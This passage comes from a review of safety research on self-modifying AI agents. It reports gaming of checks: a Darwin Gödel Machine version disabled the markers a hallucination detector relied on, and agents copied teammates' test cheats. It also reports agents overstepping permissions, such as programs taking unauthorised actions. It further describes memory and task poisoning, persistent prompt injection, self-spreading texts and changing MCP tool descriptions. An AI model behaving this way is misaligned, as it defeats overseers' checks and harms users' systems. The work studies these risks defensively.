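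In a follow-up with two combinations, most of the increase in harm came after the first three malicious tasks. Harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The share of harmless tasks the agents completed also rose after the first three, from 30.0% to 55.3%, so a team that tracked only usefulness would have seen an improvement. Checking skills both when the agent wrote them and when it retrieved them cut harm on OpenClaw from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also reduced completed work from 53.3% to 40.7%. SecureClaw, an existing security add-on, cut harm to 4.7% with 60.0% of the work completed, so the more elaborate method is hard to recommend on these numbers.

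Removing the memories helps test whether they are the cause. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for unsafe changes in agent memory, models gave substantially fewer unsafe answers when they faced the same questions without the accumulated memory.

### Losing old abilities while learning new tasks

A lesson that is correct for one task can be wrong for the next. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four streams of tasks, each of which changed without notice every 50 tasks. One stream moved between three databases. Another kept the same tools but changed the correct procedure. A third moved from simulated science experiments to tool use and then to database queries, and the fourth combined these kinds of change. All the agents used Gemini 3.6 Flash with fixed weights.

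After each block, Chen and colleagues tested the agent on separate tasks from every group in the stream. If $B_k$ is the starting accuracy on group $k$ and $A_k$ is the accuracy at the end of that group's block, the gain from training is $A_k - B_k$. The loss is any drop below $B_k$ before the group's block begins plus any drop from $A_k$ by the end of the stream. The figures below are in percentage points and averaged over the four streams, where the starting accuracy averaged 62.0%.

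| Method | What it changes | Gain from training | Loss from other blocks | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | One shared section of the system prompt | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | A store of memories, from which it retrieves one per task | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | Prompt, memory, skills and control code | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The loss column includes temporary drops, so subtracting it from the gain does not give the final column. Most groups have only 50 test tasks, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

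The stream with a changed procedure produced the sharpest reversal. In its first block, users left out necessary details and the agent had to ask for them. In the second, users supplied everything and the scoring penalized needless questions. GEPA first learned to ask, then rewrote its prompt to act at once. On test tasks with missing details, the agent went from asking in 29.8% of attempts to 11.2%, and the accuracy gain shrank from 15.5 points to 2.5. A rule such as "Ask if a detail is missing; otherwise act" would have worked in both blocks, but each rewrite suited only the current one.

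ReasoningBank kept the old memories but still lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on those tasks. Requests in the two blocks used almost the same words, so no similarity threshold could have separated them, and the harness retrieved a memory from the opposite procedure for 52% of the test tasks with missing details.

Large differences between subjects sometimes helped preserve earlier lessons. When the stream moved from science experiments to tool use and database queries, GEPA added new sections and kept the science rules word for word, with no forgetting. In the combined stream, however, it condensed seven database sections totaling 3,386 characters into one section of 1,034 characters. The four-point gain on one of the databases then disappeared.

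Five months earlier, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* and tested a remedy. They examined workflows, skills, weights and memory. In the workflow test, an optimiser started with a procedure for simple airline, retail and telecom requests and revised it using failures on complex ones. It kept adding validation steps, each of which made sense after a particular failure, but together they made the agent reject valid actions that looked slightly unusual. In the skills test, the agent moved from algebra to geometry to number theory. Its skill library had limited room, so new skills replaced the least-used old ones.

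Their remedy, Capability-Preserving Evolution, penalises changes to whatever supported earlier successes:

$$R_t = \arg\min_R \left[ L_t(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R, R_{t-1}) \right]$$

Here R is the part of the agent under revision, $L_t$ is its error on the new tasks, Ω is the distance from the previous version, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalises that distance. For a workflow, applying the penalty means telling the optimiser which goals, output limits and precautions from the original it must preserve. For skills, it means merging similar entries and protecting useful ones from deletion. Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty limits forgetting, but the proof assumes that R can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which is true of weights but not of a list of rules. For playbooks, the evidence that the penalty limits forgetting therefore comes from the experiments.

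With GPT-5.1 as the optimiser, the protected workflow completed 52.8% of simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for the unprotected one, and 33.4% of complex tasks, compared with 23.9%. The benefit for skills was much smaller, between 0.3 and 2.6 points. Because these comparisons are between two agents after revision, they show that protection helped, but the 11-point difference on simple tasks does not measure how much the unprotected agent forgot.

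Both groups found that revising for current tasks can worsen performance on earlier ones. Yu and colleagues treat this damage as a general result of unconstrained self-revision. Chen and colleagues, who did measure starting accuracy, found a net gain on most streams, and on one stream two of the three methods caused no forgetting. These later results support the weaker claim that forgetting is common and depends on how closely the new tasks resemble the old. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping task-specific rules separate and retrieving memories using more than similarity in wording, but they tested neither.

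### Taking over another agent's work record

An agent can also pick up bad habits from work it did not do. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund in which the system prompt told the agent to maximise profit while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. They measured drift as

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in stocks that serve the goal} - \text{money in stocks that oppose it}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

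so an agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks scores 0.2, and one that has abandoned its goal scores 1.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while every newer model showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten steps. Although the system prompt still specified profit as the goal, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning on, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

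In a harder version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini, only GPT-5.1 reliably reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget, though it could also be a failure to finish the job. Unclear instructions contributed in some cases. In the first test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt spelled out the requirement to use the whole budget.

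The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients by insurance status. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift there after taking over under pressure. It had been the best model outside the GPT-5 family at following the system prompt when a user message contradicted it, so that simpler test would not have identified it as vulnerable. Newer models may be more resistant, but passing a test from a clean start is still poor evidence that a child will resist drift when it begins as a "fork", with a copy of its parent's whole conversation.

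*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a similar effect with cheating. Agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and were told not to use special tricks to pass it. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Cheating rates varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

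Cheating also depended on what passed to the next agent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Passing on notes instead of the full record may therefore filter out some bad habits, but it would not remove a refund policy already in the notes.

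### When accumulated lessons help

Forbidding agents to learn would avoid all these problems but give up real improvements. ACE's playbooks raised scores on AppWorld considerably, and all three methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison outperformed the unrevised agent on average. Both results come from settings where similar tasks recurred.

In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) tested agents that see each task only once. AppWorld suited this kind of learning because its tasks are related and use the same interfaces. Hu tried to improve on ACE by giving the component that writes the lessons its own memory across tasks, but neither of two versions reliably helped. With a smaller model, one version produced a much longer playbook and did worse. On Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied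 tools, ACE showed no consistent advantage over agents that learned nothing.

Hu audited 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed, looking for the reasons. All 74 had some problem in the benchmark itself, and Hu found a well-supported agent error in only 35. In the other 39, an agent that changed its playbook because of the failed score might have been correcting a mistake it had not made. Because Hu selected tasks with frequent failures, the results don't generalize to the whole benchmark. Agents could easily be misled in the same way outside a benchmark, for example when a customer gives a low rating because the delivery was late.

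### How a bad lesson shows in the log

In the log of the database agent, a bad lesson might look like a run of successes. These entries are invented:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:20 | db-2 lag 45 s. Restarted db-1. Lag 1 s after four minutes. Task succeeded. |
| 3 March, 14:26 | Added lesson 41: "Restart the primary to clear replication lag." Source: this task. |
| 17 March, 02:10 | db-3 lag 20 s. Retrieved lesson 41. Restarted db-1. Lag 1 s at 02:40. Task succeeded. |
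| 17 March, 02:41 | Lesson 41 marked helpful, 2 of 2. |
| 9 April, 11:05 | db-2 lag 70 s. Retrieved lesson 41. Restarted db-1. |

The second success doesn't support the lesson. Under rule 3, the nightly backup raises lag on db-3 to about 20 seconds, and the lag would have cleared without a restart. The agent still counted the restart as a success, so by April the lesson had a perfect record even though it was based on one coincidence.

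A reviewer could have caught the lesson on 3 March, because its only source was a single task in which the agent had broken rule 11. That check requires the harness to record the source of every lesson, and the harness should also record which lessons enter each prompt. Mao and colleagues saved every version of the skill library and every retrieval, so they could separate the unsafe skills that agents later used from those they didn't. In Chen and colleagues' streams, a log of retrievals would have shown that an agent facing a new kind of task was getting all its advice from a different kind of task.

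Counting how often an agent takes particular actions can reveal a lesson that nobody noticed when the agent wrote it. If refunds or restarts suddenly rise, or the agent starts asking users fewer questions, a reviewer can search backwards from that date for the lesson that may have caused the change. Some lessons may remain after the system they describe has changed, so the log should also record that system's version. Then if someone repairs the nightly backups, for example, a reviewer knows to recheck every lesson that mentions them.

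## Losing safeguards when versions are chosen by score

A safeguard can disappear from a family of agents when software produces many versions of an agent and makes more copies of the high-scoring ones, even if no rewrite drops the safeguard and no agent learns a bad lesson.

### Copy, edit, score, keep

The process starts with one agent or a small group. Software copies a version, a model edits the copy, and a benchmark scores the result. The software then chooses which versions to copy next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes this as variation, selection and inheritance. In its example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it, while the other saves it as a skill and gets a high score, so later versions inherit the skill.

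Selecting versions by score protects only what the score measures. If an edit deletes a safeguard that no benchmark task needs, the new version scores as well as its parent and can still be selected. A safeguard that takes time or tokens is more likely to be lost, because versions without it may score higher. Lin and colleagues call this "safety erosion through selection" and expect it to remove the safety checks from a tool library over many generations.

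Suppose a company breeds versions of the database agent and scores them on how quickly they bring a replica back. Rule 12, the row-count comparison, adds several minutes and almost never finds a problem. Half the versions have the rule, and it costs them 10% of their copies per generation, so they leave nine copies for every ten that the others leave. The odds, meaning the number of versions with the rule divided by the number without it, start at 1 and shrink by a tenth each time:

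$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times (1 - s)^n$$

Here s is the disadvantage of having the rule and n is the number of generations. After 20 generations the odds are 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so about 11% (0.12 / 1.12) of the versions still have the rule.

| Share with the rule at the start | Cost per generation | After 20 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 45% | 38% |
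| 95% | 10% | 70% | 9% |

No edit deletes rule 12 in this example. Every child matches its parent on this rule, so a reviewer who compares the two won't notice the loss. The reviewer can detect it only by counting how many current versions have the rule. The calculation assumes a large population. In a population of twenty, chance could eliminate the rule sooner or preserve it.

Selection by score also favours checks that raise the score. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that automatic optimisers repeatedly invent checks that run before an agent may finish, because stopping too early is a common cause of failure on coding benchmarks. Lin and colleagues' claim that selection "systematically eliminates" safety tooling is therefore too broad. Rule 12 would spread if the company's tests included replicas with missing rows and the score fell sharply whenever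 an agent declared one of them healthy.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with benchmark tests.

Their system, DGM, began with a single coding agent that had a command line and a basic file editor. Each iteration had four steps:

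1. The software drew a parent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. A reasoning model read the parent's log from a benchmark task and proposed a general improvement.
3. The parent wrote the improvement into a copy of its own code, which became the child.
4. The child attempted ten tasks, and more if it did well. It entered the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), a study of DGM's released logs, gives the rule for drawing a parent:

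$$P(\text{parent}) \propto \frac{\sigma(10(s - 0.5))}{1 + c}$$

Here s is the version's score, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A childless version that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless one that solves 20%. Once the stronger version has nine children, that advantage is almost gone. Weak versions therefore always have some chance of becoming parents. This helped because the line leading to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

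After 80 iterations, DGM had raised its score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Two simpler systems did worse, one that always used the original agent as the editor and one that had no archive. The gains carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which DGM had not used. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%, so DGM had found real improvements to the harness.

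The archive's entry test checked only whether an agent could run and edit code. A child that passed could have lost any of its safeguards and still become a parent.

### A perfect score without the improvement

In long sessions, DGM's model sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, when no tool had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's own account of the project, reports that these invented logs stayed in the prompt, so the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

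Zhang and colleagues gave DGM a separate run of 150 iterations to fix this. The harness added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool result. A version could earn up to one point for avoiding detected imitations. Once it had avoided them, it could earn up to one more for using tools in every model call. Zhang and colleagues hid the detection code from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

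One version scored 1.67 by keeping better records of tool use and filtering out invented results. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped recording the markers the detector relied on, so the detector found nothing, but the model could still invent results. A team that chose the top scorer would have picked this version over the one that had made real progress.

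The researchers noticed because DGM stored each version's code changes and parent, which let them read the edit that came just before the perfect score. That edit replaced the markers with a more structured record, and its comments described it as a change of format. A reviewer who didn't know what the markers were for could easily have approved it as tidying.

This was one run, and DGM scored each version on only three tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that such cheating was more frequent when the agent could see the detection code. Hiding the code evidently didn't prevent the cheating, since an agent can disable a detector without having read its code.

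In the main coding runs, Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) later used a broader test, counting any edit that undermined how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its versions, whatever the reason. The auditing model flagged 63.1% of DGM's iterations. The lineages of the final best agents contained an average of 3.5 such edits in DGM and 5.2 in HyperAgents, a successor. Some of these edits were made in the first ten iterations and stayed in the lineage until the end, 80 to 100 iterations later.

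In tests with planted edits, the auditing model caught about 75% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of their harmless counterparts. A real change contains many harmless edits, and each could trigger a false alarm, so the 63.1% figure may be too high. The persistence of flaws is more worrying than the exact figure, because once a version with a flawed edit scores well, its descendants inherit the flaw along with whatever made it successful.

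### What later systems changed

Many of DGM's successors mainly make the search for improvements more efficient. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the performance of all their descendants, according to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), and Group-Evolving Agents combine work from different branches. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent learn from several of its own attempts at once, or from another lineage's attempt at the same task. The system raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. The final score is about three times DGM's, but the model is much newer than the one DGM used.

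None of these changes protects safeguards that the score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers without network access, which limits the damage a bad version can do during the search. They warn that a bad edit can persist in descendants, and did not audit the evolved agents for safety.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator change along with the agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a higher score then doesn't necessarily mean an improvement by any fixed standard. Anyone comparing versions would need to rerun them all under one frozen evaluator.

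Other systems have changed the rule for accepting a new version. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing grading scripts and logs where the agent cannot write to them, and using a gate that rejects edits that do worse on tasks not used in the search. In their experiment, one edit raised an agent's limit from 12 turns to 18. The agent's score rose on the development tasks but fell on the validation tasks, and it exceeded the token limit, so the gate rejected the edit. The gated agent solved 40.0% of 40 held-out tasks, compared with 42.5% for an agent with no gate, while using about a tenth as many tokens. That is a good trade-off, but the gate measured only solved tasks and tokens, so it would have let an edit remove rule 12.

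A third approach includes safety in the score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by Rosser and Foerster in which an evolutionary search aimed at safety improved it by 79.4%. *SHE* (2026) describes a system that accepts a new version only if a joint measure of safety and usefulness improves. Between rounds 5 and 17, the system rejected every candidate, including some that had improved on a single measure.

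However, a safety score can also be gamed. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that one variant's perfect safety score on the tasks that guided the search was an artefact. Its developers therefore give no weight to their system's score of 93.3 on those tasks and rely instead on tasks that the editing model was never shown.

### Separating selection from chance

DGM's marker case involved selection, but the agent had also been shown its own results and made edits that looked deliberate. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) removed that complication by using agents that had no memory, received no feedback and did not know they were competing.

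Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. For 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each output token cost 1. To replace a bankrupt agent, the software picked one of the five most profitable survivors, and a model rewrote that survivor's prompt "with variation".

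A third condition had no money. Each round, the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. The results below are averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Mistakes cost money | Tokens cost money | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
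| Final agents from the leading founder | 47% | 93% | 32% |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Replacements per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |

Even with no selection, the leading founder's descendants made up 32% of the final agents. Each founder's share would have been 5% if all 20 had left equal numbers of descendants, but random removal and copying let some lineages grow while others died out. A team that sees one lineage grow to a third of a small population therefore can't conclude from that growth that the lineage's prompt is better.

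The 93% in the token market is far above that level. Turnover there was almost the same as in the random condition, so faster replacement can't explain the difference. The 47% in the accuracy market is closer to what chance produced, but that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so fewer changes could happen by chance. The 15-point gap probably understates the effect of selection there.

Turnover differed between the two markets because of how much agents gained or lost per round. At the start, an average agent lost about 210 units per round in either market. By the end, an agent with 94% accuracy earned 70 units per round (100 − 0.06 × 500) in one market, so bankruptcies became rare. In the other, an agent that used 160 tokens still lost 60 units per round, so pressure for shorter answers continued.

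The random condition is also a better baseline for measuring how selection affected accuracy. Without selection, accuracy drifted up to 67%, perhaps because the rewriting model tends to add instructions, although with ten runs the rise could be chance. Accuracy in the token market ended 57 points lower, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. In this model, working through a problem uses tokens and makes the answer more accurate, so charging for tokens removed both the working and the accuracy it brought.

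Late prompts in the accuracy market included sanity checks such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "no reasoning, no steps shown, no explanation". Asking for checks was an advantage in the first market but led to bankruptcy in the second. Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one type of problem, and they adjusted the settings in a pilot, so the speed of the change is weak evidence of how fast prompts would change in real companies. But many companies do track what their agents cost more closely than whether each answer is right.

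### Failures that outlast the tests that found them

Selection can also preserve a known failure. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that decide whether an agent may act, for example by checking whether a user has consented. A fixed language model edited the programs, so any difference between generations came from the inherited program, its history and the rules for choosing versions. The model's usual instruction was to reduce the cost of running the program while obeying every permission rule.

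The original program might check with the permission service before every action. A later version makes fewer requests by saving the result and checking again only when the user's access token changes, and it passes all the tests. If the service then adds a kind of permission that someone higher up can withdraw without changing the token, the later version will keep acting on withdrawn permissions, while the original will still behave correctly.

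The researchers introduced changes like this after four generations. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then took unauthorised actions, although all had passed the full earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead. Qwen3 Coder's programs stayed correct, as did every original program.

Old scores then kept the unsafe programs in use. In 48 histories, the researchers stored programs in archives that used either DGM's selection functions or OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system. In 22 histories, ranking by the scores from before the change preserved the same unsafe programs through 100 edits, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. The scores were accurate records of tests that no longer covered the current rules.

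Retesting every stored program and updating its score removed all unsafe choices on the main tests. On a separate set with new combinations of events, the number of unsafe programs after 60 edits fell from 25 to 3. Shah and Kathrotia therefore advise developers to retest archived versions whenever safety rules change. In a related comparison of 72 histories, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs running, while retesting the programs chosen to run left none.

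Failures can also persist without any change in the rules. Many systems keep the current version if they reject all the proposed replacements. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests, so this policy left a program that was known to fail running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14.

The starting point for repairs also affected whether they worked. Editors spent six generations trying to repair 42 failed programs, either by revising the failed version or by starting afresh from the original. Revising left 14 programs unsafe, while starting afresh left one. With stronger editors the difference almost disappeared, but some of their programs were still wrong in the generations before the repair, so a safe version is still needed to run in the meantime.

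These protections did reduce the savings. In the main study of 288 matched starts, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared several policies over 12 generations:

| Policy | Programs fully correct at the end | Average saving in running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the current version for lower cost | 193 of 288 | 60.9% |
| Revise the current version for clearer code | 244 of 288 | 33.1% |
| Revise for lower cost, but return to a tested earlier version when needed | 288 of 288 | 43.5% |

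Some of the 60.9% saving came from programs that had stopped doing necessary work, so protection gives up less real saving than the 17-point gap suggests. The savings also exclude the cost of testing, which was greater than the savings when a version handled only one batch of work. Editors who had only to make the code clearer still broke 44 programs (second row), so pressure to cut costs was not the only cause of failure.

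All of these tests started from a correct program and a complete statement of the rules, which a company may not have. An original program can also become outdated. In another test, a new requirement for receipts made every stored version wrong, including the original, in all 24 histories. The safe policy was then to stop the agent until the editor produced a version that passed, which took one generation in 23 histories and two in the other.

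## Changes that come from outside the agent

Outsiders can change an agent's inherited configuration without access to its files. The agent may save their text in its own memory or instructions, or use a tool whose description comes from their server.

### From a web page to a permanent note

Suppose the database agent encounters an unfamiliar error on db-3, searches the web and opens a forum post that recommends restarting the primary. If the agent only reads the post, the advice disappears when the session ends. But some harnesses have the model write a short note afterwards about what worked, and the note may repeat the advice. The next session loads the note from the agent's own memory, so the advice looks like a lesson from experience.

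The forum post appears in the record of only one session. But once its advice is in a note, it becomes an input to every later update of the agent's files, even if the author deletes the post the next day. A child agent receives the advice because its creator copies those files. Lin and colleagues call this Lamarckian propagation, after the biologist who thought that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

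Researchers tested 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source framework built around self-revision. All 40 persisted, and the framework's security scanner had a block rate of only 2.5% on this route. Because the researchers designed the attacks themselves, the result shows how weak Hermes's defenses were but doesn't measure how often agents save hostile text in ordinary use.

A saved instruction does harm only if the harness later puts it back into the prompt and the model follows it. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested both steps with two commercial models. The agents first did tasks that led them to a page with a planted instruction, then did 20 unrelated tasks. When memory stored the raw history, the agents followed the instruction in about 77% of the later tasks. When a model condensed the history first, the rate fell to about 12% with one method and to between 3% and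 15% with another.

Condensing can therefore remove planted instructions as well as legitimate rules. Yang and colleagues don't consider it a defence, because an instruction that survives it may become a short, permanent rule. However, their agents with searchable memory went through 300 rounds of baited tasks before the unrelated tasks, far more exposure than most agents would have.

### How text changes as agents pass it on

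Agents can also save text from other agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They built chains in which two agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history. An idea could reach a third agent only if the second had saved it in a file. Each agent had a SOUL.md identity file, which the harness placed in its system prompt, and an ordinary memory file.

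The researchers used an automated search to find starting texts that spread well, and ran them through up to ten agents. At each step, a model judged whether the recipient's files would lead it to pass something on. They also asked the agents questions that would reveal the original belief, and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

In several chains, the original belief faded from the message, but the message spread just as well. A text about the rights of AI systems became a general practice of treating the next agent as real. One about American dominance became a note on the agents' dependence on Linux and a common type of processor. Another merged with OpenClaw's default SOUL.md and now included that file's advice to be resourceful and direct.

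The request to pass something on was the part that survived. The experiment favoured this outcome, because the researchers continued each chain only from agents whose files still encouraged spreading. A real network would have the same filter, though, because a message that no longer encourages spreading stops there. Texts that asked for word-for-word copying changed less, and some kept their original belief mostly intact over all ten hops. In longer runs, Papadopoulos and colleagues found some evidence that altered versions adapted to spread better.

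A reviewer who searches a lineage for the wording of the first planted text could miss later versions that are worded differently. It is better to search for instructions to copy text into another agent's files.

The identity file, SOUL.md, also deserves closer attention than the other files. In tests with texts that asked for a particular action, 88% of the agents that saved the text put it in SOUL.md, and they passed it on in 55% of their encounters. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17% of theirs, mostly because they never mentioned it to the next agent.

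A one-paragraph warning against self-spreading instructions, added to SOUL.md, almost completely stopped these texts from spreading. The researchers then tried more than 150 new texts designed to get past the warning, and none spread beyond the first recipient. This follow-up used only Claude Haiku 4.5. Some models resisted even without a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the texts when they were already in its own identity file, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku.

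Lin and colleagues divided self-evolving agents into 25 combinations of component and stage, and judged that 17 faced critical threats with no effective defence. The success of a one-paragraph warning suggests that their judgement is too pessimistic for text containing an open request for agents to copy it. The warning would do little against the forum post, however, because the post contains no such request and the harness routinely saves the advice.

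Self-spreading text also seems to have had little success outside experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found about 2,000 that were meant to spread something. A few accounts had written most of the copies, and the search found no clear sign of an agent passing on a message it had received from another agent.

### Practice tasks that teach an unsafe rule

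An outsider can also influence a self-modifying agent through the tasks it practises on. Shah and Kathrotia mention that poisoning "even a few training tasks" can lead an agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks. This finding comes from *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026). The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler that reinserts its own hidden flaw even when someone rebuilds it from clean source code.

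Roesner and Kohno's main experiment concerned HTTPS certificates, which let a program confirm that it has reached the right server. If the program skips this check, an attacker between it and the server can read or alter the traffic. They wrote five tasks that asked for code to fetch a web page. Every test server had a certificate that an ordinary check would reject, so an agent could pass only by switching the check off. Switching it off is sometimes reasonable for a company's internal servers. A clean set had the same tasks but valid certificates.

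Researchers gave clean and poisoned sets of tasks to three self-modifying coding agents, DGM, HyperAgents and SICA. SICA improves itself by editing its own instructions. The revised agents then attempted ten new tasks three times each, on ordinary sites with valid certificates. None of the 30 solutions in any run with the clean set disabled the certificate check, while all 30 did in each successful run with the poisoned set.

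Roesner and Kohno then kept revising one contaminated version of each agent on other tasks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions switched off the check.

| Agent and model | After the poisoned tasks | After further clean tasks | After general security tasks | After tasks designed to remove the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM (altered), Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
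| HyperAgents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The clean tasks didn't remove the rule because code without a certificate check passes them just as easily. The general security tasks included one on certificates, but it didn't mention HTTPS, so the contaminated agents often solved it without triggering the rule. Only the tasks written with knowledge of the flaw had much effect. Even then, HyperAgents alone deleted the rule entirely, while SICA kept a conditional version and DGM kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one.

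SICA's panel of three AI reviewers approved the unsafe rules. In one run, the model editing the agent had written that its rule disabled the check for every HTTPS operation. The reviewers asked only for simpler wording, and the rule stayed.

In these experiments, the "few" poisoned tasks were all five of the agent's practice tasks. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds would have the same effect. They also had to alter DGM's prompt, because in early trials the original, a request for general improvements, never led the agent to write the kind of tool the attack needed. Even with the altered prompt, the attack failed with two other models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, resisted the attack in DGM but not in SICA or HyperAgents, so testing the model alone would not have shown whether the agent was safe.

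A second set of tasks taught all three agents to skip signature checks on login data, which they did in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 solutions. Attempts to teach a custom backdoor mostly failed, apparently because the agents treated it as a peculiarity of one task. The attack worked best when the unsafe code was familiar to the model and had some legitimate uses.

### How a tool can change after approval

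Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness gets each tool's description from the server that offers the tool and puts it in the model's prompt. The harness then sends the server any tool calls the model writes.

When a user approves a server, they approve the tool descriptions it offers at that time. Whoever runs the server can later replace a tool's description while keeping its name. Unless the harness compares the new text with the approved text, the model receives the replacement without anyone reviewing it. The protocol's message about a changed tool list is weak protection because it comes from the same server that made the change.

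The company that supplies the database agent's lag-measuring tool might add a tip to the tool's description, such as "If lag persists, restart the primary." Even if the tip is well meant and all twelve rules are still in the playbook, the model's prompt now contains advice that can conflict with rule 11. Copying the agent's folder doesn't prevent this, because the description may not be in it. Two children created from identical folders in March and June could therefore start with different instructions. A tool's behavior can also change while its description and version stay the same, which is a separate testing problem.

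### What the registry records show

The official MCP registry is a public catalogue where publishers list servers under fixed names. Two studies measured how often its entries change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots covering 89 days, during which the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected the version histories of all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. Of these, 8,900 had more than one version, which gave 37,160 transitions between consecutive versions.

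| | Bharti's 89-day panel | Kraishan's census |
|---|---|---|
| Servers compared | All those listed at the start of each window | Those with more than one published version |
| Any tracked part of the entry changed | 11.9% within 30 days, 19.1% within 89 | 51.1% |
| Description changed | 3.3% within 30 days, 6.9% within 89 | 36.4% |
| Address moved to a different host | Not counted separately | 4.2% (370 servers) |

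The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to. The 3,242 servers whose descriptions changed in the census make up 36.4% of the servers with several versions, but only 15% of the whole registry. The census also covers up to eleven months and includes each server's first days, when changes are most frequent. In one group of servers that Bharti followed from their arrival, the rate of description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth.

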